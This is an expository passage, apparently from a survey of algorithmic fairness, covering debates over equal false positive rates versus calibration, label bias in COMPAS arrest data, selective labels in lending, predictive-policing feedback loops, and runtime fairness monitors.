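In this example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. The false positive rates differ because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly close calls. No one in room B is treated unfairly because of the room they are in, so fairness can't require equal false positive rates. Hedden tests ten other criteria and rejects all of them except calibration within groups.

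A small change to this example also shows that, under a single cut-off, the group with the higher base rate doesn't always have the higher false positive rate, though Long presents this link as necessary. If four people with 0.75 coins join room A and three of them get heads, its base rate rises to 54%, above room B's 50%. But its false positive rate is 4 in 11, or 36%, still below room B's 40%. The link usually holds, but the number of close calls matters too.

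Hedden's counterexample with coins may not carry over to courts. He acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how anyone's coin lands, whereas race and gender shape people's lives and the features that algorithms use. One fair case is enough to refute a claim of necessity, but equal false positive rates could still matter in particular kinds of cases. *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden, makes this argument. Its own summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system and argues that they may still be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

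Hedden also suggests that it may be better to leave a fair algorithm alone and change the laws or services around it. Similarly, a city that wants less traffic and less inequality can charge drivers for congestion and cut taxes for low earners, rather than use one policy for both. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further. He thinks that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague relation to what happens to people, and that one has to examine the organisations and politics around it. But the designer of a risk score usually can't rewrite bail law, as Hedden acknowledges, and may only be able to choose the algorithm.

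### What calibration is good for

If calibration were always required, the impossibility theorems would be a strong objection to equal error rates. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether it is required depends on who uses the score. Their first case is a film recommender. A good film is worth +1 to the viewer and a bad one −1, so the viewer should watch whenever the chance of liking it is above one half. Ann's scores are accurate probabilities. Bob trusts his scores too, but they are inaccurate, so he watches films he dislikes and misses ones he would have enjoyed. If this happens to men in general, they are worse off than women because of their sex. Equal false positive rates would not fix this, because men's mistaken viewings might be films they had a 10% chance of liking, while women's might be films with a 40% chance, which carry a smaller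 expected loss.

Their other case is a judge deciding on parole. Ann and Bob choose for their own benefit, but the judge does not choose for the prisoners' benefit, and the decision itself harms them. Loi and Heitz count a harm of 1 to each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended, and no harm to anyone else. The average harm among people who would not have reoffended is then the share of them the judge keeps in prison. If that share is the same for men and women, neither sex is worse off on this measure, even though "high risk" may mean different things for each.

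Equal false positive rates do not give equal average harm if the average covers everyone, including people who would reoffend. With the base rates in the COMPAS table and a common false positive rate of 30%, about 15% of all black defendants and 18% of all white defendants would be mistakenly flagged. Loi and Heitz discuss averaging over everyone and show that it doesn't require calibration. It doesn't require equal false positive rates either, so the argument for them depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend.

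In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives another reason to doubt the special status of calibration. In ordinary hiring, he argues, we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### The claim of people who did nothing

The simplest reason to compare only people whose true label is negative is that they are the ones with a grievance. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point about scores that run higher for one group's negative class, whose members "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Similarly, Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil argued in 2020 that equal protection in criminal trials requires that all people face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. On this view, an innocent person may object to bearing more risk than another innocent person, whatever the police know about their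 groups.

Long replies that this intuition gets its appeal from cases without uncertainty. Suppose the organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for the caves, but there are only 120 places. An equal lottery to leave out 30 is clearly fair, and gives each of the 150 a one in five chance of missing the trip. If the organisers don't know who is short enough, they can't run that lottery and can only act on each person's probability of being short enough. A man and a woman with the same probability have the same claim to a place.

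That is a strong reply for a decision-maker trying to act well on the evidence, but a weaker reply to the innocent person, who knows more than the decision-maker does. Still, the 44.9% false positive rate isn't that person's risk either, because it is an average over innocent defendants with very different chances of a high score, such as one with no record and one with ten past arrests.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects. If only what someone would go on to do can justify detaining them, people who would not reoffend are equals, and the principle leads to equal false positive rates. If a high risk is enough to justify detention, people with equal risk are equals, and the principle supports Long's single cut-off. Most of the philosophical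 dispute seems to come down to this choice, which no statistic can settle. The choice also explains why the argument changes when a positive decision benefits the person instead of harming them. In lending, the people with a grievance are those who would have repaid but were refused. Their claim supports equal false negative rates, and it is much harder to find a grievance behind unequal approval rates among people who would have defaulted.

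### Hellman's argument from error ratios

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, separates what we should believe from what we should do. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby in a house with a bat has caught rabies, and still be right to treat the baby, because an untreated infection is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case and acquit him in a criminal one. Equal predictive value tells us how much to believe a score. Fair treatment is mostly about action, so Hellman looks to the balance between the two kinds of error. (The film case is a reminder that the two can't always be separated, since Bob acts on what the score leads him to believe.)

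English law has a traditional standard for that balance, William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Courts would plainly be discriminating if they applied this ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to black defendants. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between the two groups. In the COMPAS table, the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though the tool's designers had thought that wrongly releasing someone was the worse mistake for black defendants and wrongly jailing someone was the worse mistake for white defendants.

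Hellman admits that the appearance is misleading, because the ratio covers everyone the tool scores, including the clear cases. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met in the street, we would hope far more than ten would go free for each one convicted, with no change in the standard of proof. Groups that differ in their evidence will have different ratios under the same rule. An unequal ratio is therefore a warning sign, and she doesn't claim it is unfair in itself.

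She thinks the sign is a reason to check whether the data are wrong, which comes up again below, and whether accurate data carry an old injustice forward. Suppose that people who left school early are more likely to reoffend, and that black pupils left early because their schools were worse. A parole board that uses schooling to predict reoffending then treats people worse because others treated them badly before. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. It is a serious objection to some uses of risk scores, but it does not specifically support equal false positive rates as the remedy. Two groups with false positive rates of 10% and 20%, and false negative rates of 20% and 40%, have the same ratio of false positive to false negative rates, so they would pass her test even though their false positive rates differ.

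### When people respond to the rule

The arguments so far treat the base rates as given, but *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, each person decides whether to commit a crime by comparing the gain with the alternatives, such as a legal job, and these alternatives differ between groups. A court then sees noisy evidence about each person and convicts if the evidence is strong enough. The only thing about a person that affects this evidence is whether they committed the crime. The court wants as little crime as possible and has no preference for fairness.

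The threat of conviction deters crime only to the extent that the guilty are more likely to be convicted than the innocent. If a court convicts 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, committing the crime raises the chance of conviction by 60 percentage points.

| Evidence the court asks for | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Added risk from committing the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
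| Strong | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Weak | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

The moderate standard deters the most crime in both groups, because the evidence works the same way in each. A court that wants to minimise crime will use that standard for everyone, so the two groups will have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Suppose the court instead aims for accuracy and convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not. It then makes the fewest mistakes by requiring strong evidence in a group where 20% commit the crime and accepting weak evidence in a group where 60% do. Deterrence falls to 50 points in the first group and 55 in the second. The court is now using each group's crime rate as evidence, and an individual can't control that rate. Someone from the high-crime group who stays honest is more likely to be convicted anyway, and so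 has less to gain from staying honest.

This changes the meaning of Long's complaint about different cut-offs. Jung and colleagues' court uses different cut-offs on the probability of guilt, but it requires the same evidence against everyone. It resembles the teacher who ignores sections and so gets equal false positive rates.

The result depends on its assumptions. If the evidence is perfect for one group and noisy for the other, the best rule makes errors only in the second group, so the rates can't be equal. Jung and colleagues prove that their result still holds under certain conditions when evidence differs between groups, but they also find conditions under which other rules reduce crime more. When the police search one group more often, the optimal rule still equalises error rates among the people searched, but an innocent person in the heavily policed group is more likely to be searched.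 COMPAS is a poor match for the basic model because it scores people partly on their past arrests, which depend on much more than what they have done. The result is most persuasive where the evidence comes from something a person has just chosen to do, and Jung and colleagues mention acquiring skills as another example.

### Making one group worse off

Whichever side is right about fairness, one objection to the constraint is that a decision-maker can satisfy it by treating one group worse and nobody better. Philosophers call this levelling down. A court could equalise the rates in the COMPAS table by removing flags from about 384 black defendants who had no new arrest, or by adding flags to about 318 white defendants who had no new arrest. The second option would put hundreds more people at risk of needless detention and help no black defendant.

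Sharad Goel warns, in the abstract of a Columbia University talk on *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can also harm the groups it is supposed to protect. This can happen in the benefit version of COMPAS.

A defender of equal rates can reply that equality is one consideration among several. Falsely flagging more white defendants may remove an inequality and still be wrong, because it harms the people flagged. This is a reasonable position, but it requires a constraint beyond equal rates. A court could, for instance, also forbid any increase in either group's false positive rate. The usual formulation has no such rule, so an algorithm that minimises errors will close the gap in whichever direction adds fewer errors.

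Hellman's preferred remedy avoids the problem by making predictions more accurate. For example, housing instability might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones, so a tool that knows a defendant's race could use that factor only for white defendants. She argues that American law permits more use of race in this way than designers tend to assume. More accurate predictions can reduce both kinds of error in both groups, though they won't generally make the error rates equal.

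### Arrests and offences

The last difficulty is that ProPublica measured reoffending by counting new arrests, and nobody else in the COMPAS dispute observed reoffending directly either. Police miss some people who reoffend and arrest some who have done nothing, and the rates of these errors may differ by race. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which Oklahoma used drunk-driving arrest figures to defend stricter beer laws for young men. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because the police might arrest a reckless young man but have his female counterpart "chivalrously escorted home".

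Long accepts the point and treats it as a failure of calibration. Judges want to know the risk of reoffending, so if arrests are a biased measure of it, the scores are miscalibrated for the judges' purpose and need correcting. But he denies that equalising false positive rates is the right correction. Another reason to doubt that correction is that false positive rates are calculated from the same faulty labels.

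Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who will reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't, so the true false positive rates are equal. But the police catch 80% of reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B, regardless of the flags. In group A, 680 people have no new arrest, including 80 who reoffended without being caught. The tool flagged 120 of the 600 who did not reoffend and 56 of the 80 who did, so the recorded false positive rate is 176 in 680, or about 26%. In group B, 800 people have no new arrest, including 200 uncaught reoffenders, and the tool flagged 260 of them, or about 33%. The tool therefore appears more lenient toward group A, the more heavily policed group. If a court required equal recorded rates, the tool would have to flag more people in group A or fewer in group B, which would create a real inequality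 at the expense of group A.

Wrongful arrests can also hide harm. If officers pay more attention to people flagged as high-risk and arrest some who have done nothing, those flags count as correct predictions in the records, so the false positive rate leaves these people out.

Better labels would help. Some legal scholars recommend using only arrests for serious violent crime, which are probably less sensitive to how the police patrol, but this leaves fewer cases to learn from and predicts a narrower outcome. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that some kinds of risk may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that the state should not lock people up based on them. Where risk can be measured, she prefers that the state respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible.

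## Why the false positive rate cannot be read off past decisions

Arrest records can contain wrong labels, whereas a lender's records lack labels for many applicants, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or the problem of selective labels. It undermines the methods described above for equalising false positive rates, which all start from fully labelled records.

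### Apple tasting

The problem goes back to *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). In the standard online model, the learner sees the right answer after accepting or rejecting each case. In apple tasting, it sees the answer only if it accepted, just as a shopper finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it.

Bechavod and colleagues point out that in many settings, the decision determines whether the outcome is observed. An advertiser learns whether someone would have clicked only by showing the advertisement. An employer sees the work only of the people it hires, and police discover unreported crime only where they patrol. A parole board finds out whether a prisoner will reoffend only by releasing them. ProPublica could count true and false positives and negatives for COMPAS because it had two years of arrest data on defendants with high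 and low scores alike, but most lenders have no comparable data on the people they turn away.

One-sided feedback makes learning harder even when a perfect rule exists. Suppose a vendor offers a million apples, 1,000 from each of 1,000 varieties, and at most one variety is good. A learner that gets feedback on every apple can refuse them all until it refuses a good one, then accept only that variety, so it makes at most one mistake. In apple tasting, the learner gets feedback only on the apples it tastes. If it refuses everything, it might miss 1,000 good apples, and if it tastes each variety once, it might eat up to 1,000 bad ones. Either strategy risks about 1,000 mistakes, the square root of the number of apples.

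Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) review later results in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. When some rule in the learner's set is always right, the best learner's mistakes stay bounded or grow like √T or T, depending on the set. With full feedback, the √T case doesn't arise. Nearly all the learners known before 2025 made random choices, which would be awkward for a lender who has to explain refusals. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable learner that makes no random choices, and its mistakes grow only slightly faster than √T.

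A lender also learns less than the gambler in the bandit problem, who sees what the chosen machine pays. After refusing an applicant, the lender doesn't know whether the refusal was an error. A change in how the lender counts losses, described later with the algorithms, avoids this problem.

### The missing denominator

The lender can count the defaulters it approved once their loans go bad, but the denominator of the false positive rate also includes the people it refused who would have defaulted, and it can't count them. The false negative rate is even harder to determine, because its numerator consists entirely of refused people.

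Suppose the lender has used Rule A from the earlier example on 1,000 applicants from each group, and now looks at its own books.

| | Group M | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 510 | 640 |
| Approved and defaulted | 120 | 30 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 370 | 330 |
| False positive rate consistent with the books | 24% to 100% | 8% to 100% |
| True false positive rate | 30% | 15% |
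| False negative rate consistent with the books | 0% to 42% | 0% to 34% |
| True false negative rate | 15% | 20% |

If all 370 people refused in group M would have defaulted, the false positive rate there is 120 in 490, or 24%. If none would have, it is 120 in 120, or 100%. The true gap in false positive rates between the groups is 15 points, but the records are consistent with anything from −76 to +92 points.

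The lender can still compute each group's approval rate, so it can check demographic parity. It can also compute the share of approved applicants who repay, which is half of what calibration requires. It cannot check criteria that compare error rates without making an assumption about the people it refused.

### Equal in the records, unequal in the population

One shortcut is to compute the rates only on people with labels. Suppose groups A and B each contain 400 people who would default. The lender previously approved 200 of these people in group A and 50 in group B, and it uses those loans to check a new rule.

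| People who would default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the past | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, approved by the new rule | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| Refused in the past | 200 | 350 |
| Of these, approved by the new rule | 20 | 0 |
| True false positive rate | 30% (120 of 400) | 6.25% (25 of 400) |

The new rule has a rate gap of zero on the records, so both standard methods, post-processing and penalizing the gap during training, would accept it even with a tolerance of zero. The true gap is almost 24 percentage points. Ten times as many records would not fix this error, because it comes from which people the records include. The 1/√n errors discussed earlier shrink with more data because they come from random sampling.

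*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that when a lender uses past records to equalize approval rates among good borrowers, the group that faced the stricter standard in the past tends to remain worse off. Suppose that in both groups the good borrowers, meaning those who would repay, are spread evenly over credit scores from 1 to 10. Past lenders required a score of 5 in group A and 7 in group B, so the good borrowers on record have scores of 5 to 10 in A and 7 to 10 in B. A new lender who wants to approve half of the good borrowers in each group, and relies on these records, sets the cut-off at 8 in A and 9 in B. This approves 30% of all good borrowers in A and 20% in B. The rate is lower in B because its records leave out more of the good borrowers with low scores.

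Kallus and Zhou prove that if past screening raised one group's recorded scores more than the other's throughout the relevant range of cut-offs, any rule that equalises true positive rates on the records will disadvantage the group that faced the harsher screening. The same argument applies to false positive rates.

Kallus and Zhou also tested this on records of stop-and-frisk, the New York policy of stopping and searching people in the street. They trained a model on the stops to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then adjusted it to satisfy equalised odds across five racial groups. "Positive" here means innocent, so a false negative is an innocent person stopped and a false positive is an armed person left alone. On the records, the false negative rate was 14% and the false positive rate was 20% in every group. For the city as a whole, they estimated that the same policy would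 stop 15% of innocent white people, 17% of innocent black people and 22% of innocent white Hispanics. It would miss 22% of armed white people and 12% of armed white Hispanics.

Those estimates come from reweighting the stop records so that a stop counts for more if people of that race and precinct are rarer in the records than in the city. This assumes that people stopped by the police resemble everyone else of their race in the same precinct, including in what made them look suspicious, which is hard to believe. The direction of the result seems more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

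A lender that has kept every application, including those it refused, can do better by weighting the applicants it approved. If it approved one in four applicants of some kind, each approved applicant of that kind counts as four. The weights are right only if past decisions depended only on the recorded features and some chance. They fail when staff overrule the score for reasons that aren't in the data. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of applicants whom staff turned down by hand because of a court judgment that the scoring model doesn't include.

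In credit scoring, guessing what rejected applicants would have done is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which most credit-scoring specialists lack. Using that sample, they found that tests on previously accepted clients were misleading. Inferring labels for rejected applicants improved the scoring model only modestly. Correcting the model's evaluation helped more, and using the corrected figures to choose acceptance rates raised profit by about 8%.

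### When decisions make the next records

So far the past decisions have been somebody else's. A learner that retrains on its own decisions creates the gaps in its own data.

Early accounts of this problem concern policing. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. The police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, though a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers sent to a targeted area would find 20% more crime there, and added those extra crimes to the algorithm's data. The gap between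 the forecasts for targeted areas and those for other areas kept growing.

The comparison with drug use assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum notes in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). The Markup (2021) adds that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had delivered to a police force. The study is evidence only about what the algorithm does with such records.

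Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide which area to patrol, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and the urn starts half red and half black. At first, B gains about 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. As B's share of the urn rises, the officer visits B more often, which makes B's lead grow faster. In the long run, B's share of patrols approaches 100% with probability 1, whereas dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B.

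If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with figures from two Oakland districts. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of the force to the district with the higher estimate, but the simulation sent all of it there. Adding crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the police go, reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

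The proposed repair is to discard some records at random. If police spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, and find a crime on half of the days in each, then 100 days produce 45 records from A and 5 from B. Keeping each record from A with probability 10% and each record from B with probability 90% leaves 4.5 of each on average, which matches the equal crime rates. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the correct division. It works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and still visit both areas.

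Refusals create a feedback loop in lending because the lender can learn from a mistaken approval when the borrower defaults, but can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose the lender with groups A and B adopts its new rule and retrains on the loans that rule produces. The number of defaulters in its records falls from 200 to 120 for A and from 50 to 25 for B. The lender now has less evidence about B than before, and none about the 350 people who were refused twice.

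The new records also can't be used to check the false positive rate of the rule that produced them. Every defaulter in them is someone the rule approved, so any rule would have a recorded false positive rate of 100% in both groups.

### Filling in the missing labels

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove this last point for true positive rates and, more generally, that a zero gap among accepted people does not guarantee a zero gap in the population. They study decisions that change the people being judged. For example, an approved borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, so the lender's choices this year affect who is creditworthy next year.

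Their alternative is to train a second model, a predictor, on the labels that do exist, and let it fill in the rest. The lender then computes the gap on a complete set of labels, some real and some predicted. The simplest case is the gap between two groups in the share of people who would repay. Write r for the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε for the amount by which the predictor overstates repayment among those refused. Then

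observed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

Suppose the predictor is 10 points too optimistic about refused people in both groups. If the lender refuses half of group 1 and a fifth of group 0, this equal error still makes the observed gap 5 − 2 = 3 points too high. A system that aims for a small observed gap can also reach it by changing whom it refuses until the predictor's errors cancel a true gap.

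Error rates are more sensitive because the predictor's mistakes change the denominator. Valdrighi and colleagues derive this for true positive rates, and the same holds for false positive rates. In group M above, Rule A approved 120 defaulters and refused 280. If the predictor finds only 180 defaulters among the refused, the estimated false positive rate is 120 in 300, or 40%, instead of the true 120 in 400, or 30%.

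At least for the gap in repayment, the true gap stays within a tolerance if the observed gap and the predictor's contribution each stay within half of it. The lender can't measure the predictor's contribution because it depends on refused people. Valdrighi and colleagues bound it by testing the predictor on accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. The bound tightens as the accepted and refused populations become more alike. This pushes their algorithm, SELLF, to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse, and to refuse fewer people in a group for which the predictions are uncertain.

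They tested it in three simulations that started from real data. In the lending simulation, the tolerance was 5 points and the fairness measure was the gap in true positive rates.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Final funds (starting from 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three constrained methods that measure the gap among accepted people | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
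| A constrained method that sees every true label | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The three methods in the second row are designed to limit a gap that is always zero, so they behave as though unconstrained. SELLF did as well as the method with perfect information, but its profit was 246, compared with 625 for the unconstrained lender. Results in the other simulations were less clear. When the aim was equal accuracy on COMPAS data, SELLF's gap was 5 points, compared with 9 for the unconstrained method. In a simulation of school admissions based on a Brazilian exam, no method came close to meeting the tolerance, not even the one with access to every label.

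All of these agents trained for 500,000 simulated steps, and the table shows their behaviour after training. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a policy to learn from it may be infeasible when the stakes are high, and suggest adapting their results to historical data.

### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing labels are

The lender could also avoid guessing how the refused applicants would have behaved, and draw only the conclusions that hold however they would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) does this for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The frontier is the Pareto front, as described earlier, for the error rates of two groups and the gap between those rates. Whether a rule is on the frontier also matters in law. In the United States, a hiring practice with a disparate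 impact can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

The test assumes that each missing label agrees with the decision of the rule under review. Suppose the rule refuses everyone with a certain profile. Among 100 such applicants, past lenders approved 70, of whom 60 repaid and 10 defaulted. The other 30 have no label, so the test counts them all as defaulters. Refusing all 100 is then wrong 60 times, and approving them all is wrong 40 times. This is the worst case for approval, so approving makes fewer errors whatever the missing labels are. If past lenders had approved only 40, of whom 35 repaid, refusing would be wrong at least 35 times and approving up to 65 times, and the records could not show which decision makes fewer errors.

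The full test applies this comparison to all profiles and both groups at once. Liu and colleagues prove that if a rule fails it, a single alternative makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. This result doesn't require past decisions to have depended only on recorded features. If they did, and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, one can find the frontier itself using weights like those of Kallus and Zhou.

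The test doesn't yet cover equal false positive rates, because it measures fairness by demographic parity, which needs no labels. The gap in false positive rates would itself depend on the missing labels. The test also requires every profile to include some approved people who repaid and some who defaulted. If past lenders never approved anyone with a given profile, there is no data to reweight or compare. The lender then has to approve some of those people before it can learn anything about them, and the simplest way to ensure this is to approve everyone for a while.

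## Fair on average, fair in every round, fair to each person

The gap in false positive rates stays at zero while the lender approves everyone, but the lender then moves to other policies and revises them as borrowers repay or default, so it may deploy hundreds of policies in 1,000 rounds. The constraint stated earlier covers one policy and can be extended to a sequence of policies in more than one way. A reviewer of the paper by Bechavod and colleagues asked what was special about being fair in every round. A learner could instead have equal false positive rates on average by the end of the run, or give each person the same chance of a false positive whatever their group. These requirements differ considerably in what they forbid and how much regret they add.

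### Equal rates by the end of the run

Suppose that every day, ten applicants from each group would default if given a loan. On even days the lender approves four of the ten from group M and one of the ten from group F. On odd days it does the reverse.

| | False positive rate, M | False positive rate, F | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even days | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Odd days | 10% | 40% | −30 points |
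| 100 days together | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

After 100 days the lender has approved 250 of the 1,000 would-be defaulters in each group, so its rates are equal on average, although it discriminated every day. A man who applied on an odd day did not benefit from the lender's leniency toward men the day before. A learner that overcorrects for the previous week's gap would produce a similar pattern without anyone intending it.

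If the lender instead tossed a coin for each applicant to choose between the two rules, it would have a mixture like those described earlier, with a gap of zero every day.

Fairness on average makes more sense when the same party keeps coming back. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of two companies that bid equal amounts for advertising space on a website. Strictly alternating their advertisements gives each company exactly half of the views, and neither has much reason to complain, since each bids for thousands of slots. Averaging makes less sense for loans, because most people who need a particular loan apply for it once.

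### Programs that watch the average

One advantage of averages is that a program can check them while a system is running. This program, called a runtime monitor, reads the stream of decisions and raises an alarm if a fairness measure leaves its permitted range. The simplest monitor, which Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) describe in *Algorithmic Fairness* for a sequence of coin tosses, stores little more than the current average. If 40% of the first 99 decisions were approvals and the hundredth is also an approval, the new average is (1 + 99 × 0.40)/100, or 40.6%.

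Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, built monitors for error rates. For false positive rates, the monitor keeps two counts per group: the people whose label turned out negative, and how many of them the system had classified as positive. It raises an alarm when the groups' rates differ by more than 10 points. Early counts are erratic, so the monitor pulls each rate towards a prior guess γ₀ that carries the weight of κ imaginary people:

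estimated rate = (false positives + γ₀κ) / (people with negative labels + κ).

With a guess of 50% and a weight of 100, eight false positives among the first ten people give an estimate of 58/110, or 53%, instead of 80%. Baumeister and colleagues ran this monitor on the COMPAS records, where "positive" means high risk. Data on whether a defendant had reoffended were available only two years after each screening, but the monitor detected the gap less than a month after the first outcomes came in.

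With the same settings, the lender that alternates by day would never set off the alarm. Its estimated gap is largest after the first day, at 54/110 against 51/110, which is less than 3 points. The remedy is to measure over a shorter period. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose between rates over the entire history and rates over a sliding window. The paper also plots how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically on each day of December 2025. For German-language content the share was often below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, which a single figure for the month would have hidden.

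A one-day window would reveal the alternating lender's gap between groups, which a two-day window would average out. But short windows contain few people. With ten would-be defaulters per group, a lender whose true rate is 25% for both would often show a one-day gap of 20 points by chance. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) therefore attach to each estimate an error bound that tightens as the sequence grows.

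A lender still faces two obstacles: it has no labels for the people it refused, and each decision shows only whether it said yes, not how likely it was to say yes. If the policy can change arbitrarily between rounds, each policy produces only one decision, and no program can work out the policy's rates from decisions alone.

Some programs go further and override decisions to keep the average in range. In an example from Cano and colleagues, company A must get at least 40% of a website's advertising views and has had 40 of the first 100. If the website picks company B next, A's share will fall below 40%, so the program, called a shield, shows A's advertisement instead. Their own proposal flips decisions only with some probability, which rises as the average moves away from its target. In lending, a shield like the one in the example would decide applicant 101's loan partly by how the lender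 had treated the previous 100 applicants.

### Every policy, starting with the first

Bechavod and colleagues put the constraint on the policies themselves. Write π_t for the policy the lender deploys in round t. The learner satisfies the constraint with tolerance γ if

P( |Δ(π_t)| ≤ γ for every round t from 1 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Δ is the rate gap defined earlier and δ is a small number that the designer chooses, such as 0.01.

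Only one person arrives in each round, which is too few to measure a false positive rate, so the rates are again those of the whole population the applicants come from. The alternating lender fails this test in every round because each of its policies has a gap of 30 points.

The probability is over the random draw of applicants, and δ limits the chance that an unrepresentative run of early applicants leads to a violation. This limit covers all T rounds together. A learner with a separate 1% chance of failing in each round would violate the constraint about ten times in 1,000 rounds, whereas the definition with δ = 0.01 allows at most a 1% chance of any violation across all 1,000.

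This standard is demanding because the learner has to meet it without knowing the population. Suppose the lender has seen 20 would-be defaulters from each group, and a candidate policy would have approved four from each, so the observed false positive rate is 20% in both. A policy with a true rate of 30% in one group would still approve four or fewer of 20 about one time in four, so the true rates could easily be 20% and 30%. If the tolerance is 5 points, the lender can't deploy this policy yet, however good it looks.

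When the population is fixed, a learner that is fair in every round is also fair on average, because if every round's gap is within 5 points, so is the average gap. The definition applies to people's chances, so the actual counts can still come out uneven by luck. For example, a fair coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time in only about two-thirds of runs of ten tosses.

### The same chance for each person

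Those chances are still group averages. Suppose a policy approves everyone who earns more than 30,000, and 20% of the would-be defaulters in each group earn more than that. The gap is zero, but a would-be defaulter who earns 31,000 always gets a loan, while one who earns 29,000 never does.

Equal false positive rates for each person would give every would-be defaulter the same chance of approval, where the chance comes only from the lender's own randomisation and not from who happens to apply. The lender sees only the application form, so if every kind of form sometimes comes from someone who would default, every form must get the same chance and the policy becomes a lottery. The way to avoid this is to assume that the form separates repayers from defaulters perfectly and that the lender's set of classifiers contains the rule that separates them. Under that rule, every would-be defaulter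 has zero chance of approval. Assuming that the learner's set of rules contains the true one is called realisability, and few lenders could defend this version of it.

Research on fairness to individuals has mostly used a different rule, based on merit. In *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), one applicant from each of k groups arrives in every round, and the lender chooses one of them. Each group has its own unknown function that maps an application to an expected reward, such as the chance of repayment. The lender is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never in any round gives one applicant a higher chance of being chosen than another unless the first applicant's expected reward is higher.

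This rule forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one, or either of two equally good applicants over the other. It does not require equal outcomes for groups. A lender that always picks the best applicant satisfies it, so the rule does not reduce the reward of a lender who already knows the reward functions.

The cost comes from learning. A lender that isn't yet sure which of two applicants is better has to give them equal chances, and this requirement spreads. Take three groups whose members all look alike within the group, and suppose the lender's data put the chance of repayment somewhere in these ranges:

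| Group | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% to 80% |
| 2 | 45% to 65% |
| 3 | 30% to 50% |

Groups 1 and 2 might be equal, so they must have the same chance of being chosen, and the same is true of groups 2 and 3. Groups 1 and 3 therefore get the same chance too, even though the lender is already confident that group 1 is better. Joseph and colleagues call this chaining, and their algorithm chooses at random among all the groups chained to the top one.

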